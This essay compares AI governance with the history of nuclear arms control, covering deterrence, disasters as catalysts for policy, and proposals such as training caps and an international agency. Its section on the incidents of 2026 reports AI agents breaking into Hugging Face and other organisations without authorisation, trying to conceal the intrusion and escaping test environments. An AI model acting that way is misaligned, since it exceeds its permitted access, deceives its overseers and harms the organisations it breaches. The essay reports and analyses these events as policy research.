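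Rivals might cooperate more readily on AI because a country could be the first victim of its own system. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former American deputy national security adviser, who wants an AI counterpart to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. He calls it a safety technology that "you would want your competitors to use". But according to Hatz, a 2024 study by Ding found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Safety work can also raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, according to a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues.

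Autonomous AI systems would make an agreement harder to carry out once governments had signed it. A government that decided to obey the test ban could simply stop testing, but an AI agent might break a rule that its owner meant to follow. The effect lag would then include the time needed to make the systems reliable as well as to persuade governments. It is hard to say whether the shared interest in control would outweigh this difficulty.

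### Deterrence and lasting leads

Some nuclear agreements became possible partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and neither expected to escape that. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after reaching this point.

Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint. If a small lead soon disappears, both countries gain from warning each other about large training runs. If the first country to build an advanced enough system could stay ahead for good, it would have little reason to let its rival watch its work. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when Truman expected a long monopoly and felt little need to compromise. Extra warheads eventually added little to a country's power, but Klyman and Piliero think the advantages of better AI do not level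 off in the same way.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed an equivalent of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each country would know that its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure if it tried to win decisive control of superintelligence, so none would try. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, gives reasons to doubt that attacks on AI projects can be deterred. Victims may not know who launched a covert cyber attack, and a threat of severe retaliation for limited sabotage may not be believable. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, which may be quite different from what it can do.

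Existing nuclear deterrence might survive AGI. Goldstein and Salib ask whether it would, and James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks so. He argues that AGI could not make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defence, because no one could rehearse either realistically and the other side could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

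In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth contrasts the Cold War's eventual stability with an AI race that he compares to two drivers heading for a collision, each hoping the other will swerve. This somewhat overstates the Cold War's stability, given the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarms that followed. Still, the superpowers were roughly evenly matched by the time they agreed to limit their missiles. If the leading country in AI expects a lasting advantage, an agreement will probably take longer.

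The table gives the likely effect of each difference when the others stay the same.

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Likely effect on governance lag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Longer effect lag, possibly without end for published models | High |
| Checking compliance needs the other side's help | Longer agreement lag, unless technical methods are ready in advance | Fairly high |
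| Companies do most of the work | Perhaps shorter for national laws; unclear for treaties | Low |
| Many civilian uses and large profits | Longer agreement lag between rivals; perhaps shorter for product-safety rules | High for treaties |
| Frequent releases instead of one jump | Shorter proposal lag; perhaps a longer wait for treaties | Low |
| People dispute the danger | Longer agreement lag | High on direction, low on size |
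| Systems can act without orders | Longer effect lag; perhaps a shorter agreement lag | Low |
| No established balance between rivals | Longer agreement lag if the leader expects to stay ahead | Medium |

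## Will governments act on AI only after a disaster?

People who doubt that governments will regulate frontier AI in time often expect them to do it after a disaster. The nuclear record only partly supports this. The bombing of Hiroshima was the worst event in that record, but it led to no treaty on control of the bomb. Export rules were tightened within months of an Indian nuclear test that hurt nobody, partly because of the test.

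### Four shocks and what followed

| Shock | Early response | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan, after 10 months | No treaty on control of the bomb |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Nehru's call for a halt to tests, after 1 month | Partial Test Ban Treaty, after 9 years and 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, after 8 months | Partial Test Ban Treaty, after 9 months |
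| India's test, May 1974 | Exporters' list of controlled equipment, after 4 months | Exporters' common guidelines, after 3 years and 4 months |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty appears twice because fallout and the missile crisis both contributed to it. The delay was nine years if counted from the fallout and nine months if counted from the crisis. This ambiguity weakens the claim that governance follows shocks in general. At least a dozen events between 1945 and 1974 could count as nuclear shocks, including first tests by new countries, crashes of armed bombers and the shooting down of the U-2. With one every two or three years, almost any treaty would have come fairly soon after a shock.

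Some shocks also sped up the arms race. The Soviet test of 1949 led Truman to approve work on the hydrogen bomb, and Sputnik strengthened the case for building American missiles faster. Fear can lead a government to build more weapons as easily as to seek an agreement.

India's nuclear test is the clearest case of a shock that led governments to act. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States, so the test exposed a specific fault in the export rules. A handful of supplier countries could fix it without India's consent, and a committee of exporters had already been discussing the list of controlled equipment since 1971. But the guidelines the suppliers agreed on in 1977 were not legally binding.

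### Bans that came first

The Outer Space Treaty, signed in January 1967, forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons into orbit or stationing them on the Moon. The Seabed Treaty of February 1971 forbids them from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. No country is known to have done either, so governments seem to have banned these deployments before any took place.

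The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed were easy to agree on because the weapons would not have been much use there. A bomb in low orbit passes over a given target only occasionally, costs more than a missile in a silo, and is very hard to repair. A submarine could do nearly everything a seabed launcher could, and do it better. Neither ban would have ruined any company's business.

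Both treaties also allowed the military activities that governments did want. Missiles could still fly through space to their targets, and submarines could still patrol. In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military equipment from the seabed, but the United States refused, partly because it used listening devices there to track submarines. The Soviet Union meanwhile tested a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. American officials decided that the tests did not break the Outer Space Treaty.

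A shock may still have helped with the first of these bans. In October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United Nations General Assembly called on countries to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good at the time. The Seabed Treaty is the clearer example of prevention. But neither ban shows that governments will give up in advance something they expect to be valuable, as a strict limit on frontier AI would require.

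### When shocks change policy

A focusing event, in political science, is a sudden, visible harm or near-disaster that moves a problem up the political agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues rise and fall in Washington, John Kingdon found that such events seldom do this alone. They matter most when they confirm an existing worry and somebody has a proposal ready. Advocates then have a short time to push the proposal before attention moves elsewhere. Kingdon also allowed that an event could serve as an early warning if later inquiry showed it was part of a wider problem.

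Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents. Attention usually rose after a large event, but policy changed much less reliably. Change depended heavily on whether an organised group of experts or campaigners was already pressing for it. Scientists and engineers who wanted safer buildings filled that role for earthquakes. Hurricanes mostly had no such group, and discussion after them tended to concentrate on relief for the victims.

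Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one about 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. In doing so, it largely finished work it had already begun.

A country can act even when it suffered little of the harm itself. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market, and the country had fewer than twenty known cases. But a drug bill was already before Congress when newspapers reported the story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a stronger version that October.

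The nuclear cases fit this research fairly well. Kennedy and Macmillan had a draft of the partial test ban before the missile crisis, and the exporters had begun their list before India's test, while the Baruch Plan started almost from nothing. A draft alone was not enough, since Khrushchev had rejected the partial ban only two months before the crisis. Kingdon and Birkland studied decisions within one country, so their findings are a weaker guide to treaties, which a rival must also accept.

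### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to conceal the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests going back to April. Google and Meta have reported similar escapes from test environments, according to Minval.

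These incidents were poor focusing events in some respects. The victims were organisations, not a town or an industry full of angry voters, and officials and the public learned of some cases only months later, when a company chose to tell them. But the incidents confirmed many people's existing worry that AI agents might act outside human control, and the first responses came quickly. The last column below counts from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

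| Date in 2026 | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members unveil a "kill switch" bill | 7 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 33 |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses a pause in its riskier training | 46 |
| 25 September | United States and China announce an incident channel | 71 |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord | 75 |
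| 18 November | California's governor presents a plan for stronger state rules | 125 |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China | 127 |

The companies had the least to negotiate. OpenAI stopped the training that was preparing its latest models for release, and Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot without permission, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. These pauses restrained the companies' work while they lasted, but each company could decide for itself when to resume.

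The White House accord is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists its signatories as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has described his approach as encouraging "self-policing".

Members of Congress made several proposals. The House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley also proposed making companies liable for attacks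 by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). In early December, campaigners and some industry leaders were still urging Congress to act.

State legislators wrote the main American laws on frontier AI safety before the July attack, in response to warnings rather than a disaster. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents. New York had settled the text of its RAISE Act by April 2026, though the law does not take effect until January 2027.

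Newsom's new plan would build on the California law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the 85-page report recommends that companies also disclose when they lose control of a model, and that somebody check whether auditors are assessing risks properly. It also considers whether a shutdown mechanism for rogue models is feasible. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. A court can act without a new law, but a lawsuit may take years.

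### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House promised another meeting by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gives the date as 27 November and says that officials were preparing the meeting within the two countries' trade consultations. Those consultations had their own timetable, so the July attack may have sped up the incident channel without causing it.

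The AI channel took 71 days to announce, compared with almost eight months for the hotline agreement after the missile crisis. But the hotline agreement included technical details, and the line was working ten weeks later. The AI channel still needed most of its details. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by VOA, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports.

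Whether the channel is useful for early warnings could depend on the notification threshold. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the July one could meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed into the other country, but it probably would not meet Chan's.

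The announcements from November mostly concern the summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump told reporters the next day that they would create joint guardrails on AI, but he did not say what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the summit included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

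This understanding somewhat resembles the space and seabed treaties, because neither president is likely to want a machine starting a war on its own, but those treaties were written down. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed on a narrower version in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the meeting planned for 27 November settled the details of the military understanding or the incident channel.

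### The outages of November

In mid-November a series of technical failures reached ordinary people. One stopped air travel across the United States and disrupted more than 18,000 flights, while another affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts linked the disruptions to companies rushing to fix software weaknesses that AI tools had found. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, compared the weaknesses to leaks in pipes. He said an organisation that used to find one leak every month or so might now find a hundred in a day, and few systems could handle so many repairs at once.

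AI was at most an indirect cause of some of the outages. Officials said that the failures were separate and that no state had attacked. Warner said work on fibre-optic cables had halted air travel. Yet within days the White House had removed its national cyber director, although one report described his departure as amicable. Trump initially dismissed the disruption with "It's life", but he announced the guardrails with China the day after the director's removal became known. The timing alone does not show that the outages influenced him.

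Senator Mark Warner thought visible harm would matter more than warnings. He mentioned a suspected cyber attack on commercial refrigerators in France that spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. If it had happened in every large supermarket in Virginia, he told WVTF, "I think people would be revolting" (*Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, 2026). He cited the refrigerator outages and the rogue agents to argue for a law requiring companies to disclose AI-related risks. If Congress passes it, the outages may have influenced the vote as much as the rogue agents did.

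### Early warnings or false starts?

On a hopeful reading, the incidents of 2026 are a kind of warning that nuclear governance rarely had, because they revealed a danger while the damage was still small and companies disclosed them within months. American voters did not know for many years that commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, or how close the Goldsboro bomb had come to exploding, so they could not press the government to act on either.

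The Foreign Affairs article that Minval relayed takes a more pessimistic view, that incidents this remote and harmless cannot keep up political pressure. It argues that AI has not yet had its equivalent of the 1945 bombings, but that waiting for one would be too dangerous. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal mistakes with military AI would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

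The article is right that the incidents have not yet produced a binding national or international rule, but it overrates what a catastrophe can do. Fear after 1945 led to a plan that failed and a race for larger bombs. An AI disaster could likewise lead each government to demand better systems than its rival's. Bessent already argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Thalidomide and India's nuclear test also show that limited local harm can be enough to bring about new rules when a remedy is ready and a few people can adopt it.

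It is too early to choose between these readings. AP's December article appeared less than five months after the Hugging Face attack. Five months after the missile crisis, there was still no hotline and the test-ban talks had stalled over inspections. Congress took about 17 months to pass its oil-spill law, and 17 months from July 2026 is December 2027. By then Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will have controlled Congress for almost a year. If the United States has a binding federal law on frontier AI by that date, with no deadly or very costly incident in between, the hopeful reading will look much better. But Trump could veto a bill, so the lack of a law would not prove that the public had lost interest.

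A law's contents would matter as well as its date. Rules about repairing software or warning customers of outages would suggest that politicians respond to what voters have experienced. Rules for reporting and preventing loss of control would be better evidence that the July warning had influenced them. Congress might easily pass only the first kind.

The voluntary measures offer another, earlier test of whether the pressure has outlasted the news coverage. It will have done so if outside auditors are working and publishing unwelcome findings after several quiet months, or if the US or Chinese government uses the incident channel to report something that harmed nobody.

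## Which AI policies does the nuclear record support?

Writers cite nuclear history to support contradictory AI policies, from a world authority over the technology to an all-out national race. The history best supports modest measures, such as limits that outsiders can check and agreements drafted before a crisis. It offers much less support for hopes of a lasting lead.

### International control from the start

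The most ambitious proposal would put dangerous AI work under an international body before rivals have done much of it, as Lilienthal's consultants recommended for atomic energy in 1946. Some researchers have openly revived that plan, according to Hatz. They concede that it would require countries to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the years 1944 to 1951, and some are encouraging. Radical plans can become official policy. Officials who care mainly about national power may support them, and that support may be crucial. Scientists can shape the plans, though opponents will call them politically naive. But people who back international control do so for different reasons, and governments mostly muddle through, guided by domestic politics and poor information. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that a government can lose strategic,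 diplomatic or technological ground just by trying to cooperate.

The episode shows that governments will seriously discuss international control, but we can't tell from it whether control would work, because the only attempt failed. Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point about relying on a single case, and recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs instead of drawing conclusions from the outcome.

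Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will likewise see any AI plan that locks in one country's lead as unfair. A treaty that let only today's leading companies train the largest models would have this fault. But Stalin would probably have refused an even-handed plan too, so fairness may be necessary but not enough.

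The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates this lesson, since it let five countries keep their weapons and most others signed anyway. Countries may accept another country's lead if they have little wish to compete and get something in return, but a rival that wants to compete is much harder to satisfy. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a comparable AI agreement unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" means.

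Supporters of early control can answer that conditions are better now than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had, and that their economic systems were less opposed. But they acknowledged that the negotiators of 1946 had just won a war as allies and had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

### A national race for a lasting lead

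In 2024 a US government commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues for clear federal rules to secure American leadership. It opens with Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, an odd choice for that argument because Eisenhower said in the speech that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended.

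The Manhattan Project shows that a determined government can speed up a technology. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after it fully committed as in the three years before. At its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. It developed uranium and plutonium bombs by separate routes and finished the first of each no more than three days apart.

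This effort did not produce a lasting lead. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States did, and a true hydrogen bomb three years after. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. One Soviet source put the material obtained at about 10,000 typewritten pages. The Soviet Union also learned some secrets without spies. The official American account of the project, published in August 1945, included a sentence about a problem that could stop a reactor from working. The government removed the sentence from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions realised that it mattered.

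Ord concludes that AI developers can't leave safety work until just before their systems become dangerous, because rivals would be too close behind to give them time. This is good advice, but his estimate covers only how fast ideas leaked, and using them can take much longer. Soviet intelligence had the plutonium bomb's design by October 1945, almost four years before the first Soviet test. A country short of advanced chips might also need years to exploit a stolen idea, although a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product. Ord also accepts that Soviet spying benefited from an unusual number of communist sympathisers abroad.

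Nuclear history can't settle one argument for an AI race, which is that a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, whereas an atomic bomb did not help engineers design the next one. Nobody knows whether a lead would grow, but if rivals expected it to, they would have more reason to steal the leader's work or attack the leader.

Americans also misjudged two of their nuclear races. They started the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany decided against an industrial-scale effort. Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German programme. In the late 1950s, fear of a "missile gap" sped up American missile building. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Good intelligence about a rival would cost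 less than an unnecessary race.

### An agency for AI

In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international agency modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how one might work. Countries would first regulate large training runs at home, perhaps through risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency would then monitor and harmonise these national systems.

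The IAEA is a reasonable precedent for such an agency, but it developed slowly. Eleven years passed between its opening and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections general, and stricter rules came only after the Gulf War. An AI agency that developed at the same pace would be of little use in the next few years, but founding it later would delay its usefulness further.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style structure might fit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, needs substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled. Training the largest models meets the last two conditions, but running a copied model often doesn't. Vermeer would use the governance of genetic engineering as a guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. An agency could therefore sensibly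 oversee large data centres, while other bodies dealt with models already in circulation.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that participants at a Washington meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026 doubted that an IAEA-style approach would suit AI. The organisers listed gradual work on norms and confidence-building among the options. Participants also observed that policymakers often understand current AI models too poorly to write precise rules. This is a fair objection to giving an agency strong powers immediately, but it is also a reason to have a small agency that employs people who understand the models.

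An institution's sponsors also matter. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to found the IAEA. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, considers the organization's stated aims familiar and believes Beijing's real purpose is to create the institution itself. If so, Washington is likely to reject it, much as Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan.

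Some proposals add a treaty against proliferation. Under "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan that Hatz describes, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips. Exporters placed similar restrictions on nuclear equipment after India's test. But a first bomb clearly changes a country's power, whereas AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI lies on a continuous scale. A treaty would have to draw a line on that scale, and countries below it would complain that the line favoured the leaders.

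### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War form of deterrence. The sabotage they describe could range from secret cyber attacks to missile strikes on data centres.

Cold War deterrence threatened retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss. Deterrence could also rely on sabotage, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes as preventive. The sabotage would have to come before the rival finished its AI system, so someone would have to judge how close the rival was to finishing.

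Attacks on unfinished bomb programmes are therefore a better precedent, though not a very reassuring one. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed equipment that was making heavy water for German reactor research, months after Germany had given up a large-scale bomb effort. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq then built a much larger secret programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. These attackers had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation, whereas the United States and China could each destroy the other's cities today.

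In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists three ways to avert attacks on an AI project. A country can protect or hide it, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure rivals so that they see less need to attack. Protection would undermine the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors, which works only if the projects remain vulnerable. The ABM Treaty solved the equivalent nuclear problem by limiting missile defences. Under an AI version, countries would have to leave their most valuable data centres exposed to attack while they are also under pressure to guard them against theft.

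The idea's supporters could reply that rivals will consider sabotage anyway, so governments should discuss in advance what would provoke it. That is a good argument for talking, but it supports Mueller's option of reassurance, through transparency or shared technology, at least as much as it supports threats.

### Narrow limits first

The test ban is the usual precedent for starting with a small agreement that governments can check. Negotiators agreed on it quickly once they left out the tests they could not reliably detect from abroad. Hatz finds the same approach in proposals to limit a few well-defined military uses of AI that both sides want to stop and can verify.

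*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the SALT agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but paved the way for later treaties that did. This is partly right. START I benefited from the experience of counting missiles under SALT. But SALT I also left the United States and the Soviet Union free to load more warheads onto the missiles it allowed.

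A small success can also weaken the demand for a larger one. Paul Boyer describes how American activism faded after 1963, once fallout was no longer a pressing worry. Governments did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never taken effect. Campaigners who accept a narrow AI agreement will probably find it harder to keep people interested afterwards.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that governments may not be ready for arms control and could start smaller, with confidence-building measures that reduce risk through openness and cooperation without imposing limits. The US-Soviet hotline is the obvious nuclear success of this kind.

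### A cap on training beside the test ban

A cap on the size of training runs is the proposal that most resembles the test ban. Countries would agree not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation.

| | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Any nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water | Any run above a set number of operations |
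| What outsiders can see unaided | Debris, sound waves and bursts of radio energy | Large data centres, but not what their chips are computing |
| What moves out of sight | Tests go underground, where seismometers still detect many of them | Developers split runs between sites, use undeclared chips or get more from finished models |
| What continues | Warhead design and missile building | Better training methods and wider use of existing models |
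| Who could undermine it | France and China, which did not sign | Any country with enough chips that stays out |

The test ban was simple because any open-air nuclear explosion broke it. A cap on training runs would depend on a number, like the Threshold Test Ban of 1974, which limited the size of underground explosions. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. Many seismologists thought American officials had overestimated the explosions, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries tremors better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own site, and the treaty took effect two years later. Governments would probably have similar arguments over training runs, which produce no tremors to measure.

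Companies would also have reason to stay just below the limit or find ways around it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) has already complained that Nvidia has repeatedly circumvented American export controls on chips.

By a rough calculation, capping the size of training runs would slow AI progress but not stop it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in leading runs was growing about fourfold a year. Better methods were halving the computing needed every eight months, which was worth another factor of about 2.8 a year. Over three years, the two together would multiply effective computing by about 1,450. If governments froze the largest permitted run at its present size, better methods alone would multiply it by about 23.

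AI scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time computing is multiplied by the same factor, so the reduction is smaller than it looks. Measured in doublings, the cap would remove a little over half of the growth. It would remove about 45% if the computing needed for a given score halves every five months, and about 70% if it halves every fourteen months. The calculation assumes that research on methods would continue at its old speed. That research might slow down without large runs to test new ideas, or speed up as companies moved their researchers to it. Companies could also let finished models reason for longer, which the calculation leaves out.

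Halving the pace of AI development would be a much stronger restraint than the test ban placed on warhead design. It would also be much harder to negotiate, because the test ban let both militaries keep testing underground and removed a harm that voters understood, whereas many people doubt the danger that slowing AI would reduce.

A test ban in 1958 would probably have preserved the American advantage, but a training cap would let the country that was behind keep enlarging its runs until it reached the limit, while the leader waited. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China, which it considers behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, gains if everyone else slows down. This is a serious objection to a common cap, especially for an American government that sees its supply of chips as its main advantage. The United States would keep any lead in methods, though Ord's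 evidence suggests that such a lead might not last long.

### Agreements prepared in advance

Shaw and colleagues want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape AI together before today's choices limit later ones. One way would be to negotiate an agreement now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Kennedy and Macmillan benefited from having a draft ready before the Cuban missile crisis, though it contained no automatic trigger.

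Two other nuclear agreements depended more directly on triggers. In December 1979 the NATO allies announced that they would deploy new American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless talks produced limits on such weapons. The talks failed, the missiles arrived, and the Soviet delegates walked out. Four years later the INF Treaty eliminated the missiles on both sides. The threat probably helped, but so did Gorbachev's rise to power. The deployment also contributed to the tension of autumn 1983, when Petrov received his false alarm.

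The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure called "snapback". If a participant formally complained of serious violations, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. The agreement turned the veto, which had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, into a way of enforcing the rules. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, although Russia and China denied that this was legal. Snapback is only a partial model for an agreement between the United States and China, because both have vetoes and Iran does not.

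Triggers for AI would have to be easier to judge than some that companies have chosen. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, was too uncertain to show whether the company had reached its own threshold for stronger protection. Specific events would be clearer, such as the confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, or a model completing an agreed set of dangerous tasks in front of independent examiners.

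Signing early helps because neither country yet knows which will be ahead when the trigger comes. But once it comes they will know, and the leader will have a strong incentive to dispute what happened. Independent examiners would therefore need access before the event.

### Slowing down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, calls for slower AI development so that institutions have time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the same call and proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman had promised to match that commitment.

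Trump opposes slowing down and, according to the Associated Press, has vowed never to "stifle" AI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The nuclear record offers only qualified support for buying time. During the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, negotiators nearly reached a treaty, but the Soviet Union also prepared new tests. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but did not return to a more flexible plan for international control. Extra time is more likely to help if governments have a specific task to finish and can see whether anyone is preparing to break the pause.

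Zuckerberg is right that a company can delay a risky model without waiting for its competitors. The United States grounded its nuclear-armed bombers in 1968 without a treaty. That removed a danger the Air Force had created for itself, but it could not make the Soviet Union do the same. A company acting alone can reduce accidents with its own models, but its competitors may move ahead.

The nuclear record better supports Amodei's evaluators. The AEC showed the weakness of letting the builders of a dangerous technology judge its safety. Outside evaluators would be more useful if they could publish their findings and did not depend on the company they evaluate for their jobs.

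### The case against new controls

Delay also has victims, though they are harder to identify. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. More reactors would have prevented more deaths. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity were part of the reason more weren't built, but rules that made reactors slower and more expensive to build probably led to some deaths.

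The same could be true of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, a year's delay would lead to roughly 600,000 more deaths. But if the delay also reduced by one in ten thousand the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people, it would save 800,000 lives on average. Small changes in either guess would change which number is larger, and nobody can measure how much a delay would reduce the risk. A sceptic can fairly object to giving up likely medical benefits for such a speculative gain, especially if a badly designed pause left less careful developers in the lead.

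Early rules can also lock in mistakes. The plan for an Atomic Development Authority assumed that uranium was scarce and that nuclear fuel could be denatured, and both assumptions soon proved wrong. The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act obstructed cooperation with Britain until 1958. The National Institute for Public Policy considers it a more basic mistake to apply arms control methods to AI at all. It argues that weapons can be counted and capped, but AI is a general capability that countries build through industrial competition.

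This argument is persuasive against capping "AI" as a whole, but less so against rules for particular models, data centres or incidents, which can be counted. Governments can also write rules that expire unless renewed. The SALT I limit on missile launchers ran for five years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 before its members made it permanent in 1995. But an expiry date may fall when relations are too poor to agree on a replacement, as it did for New START.
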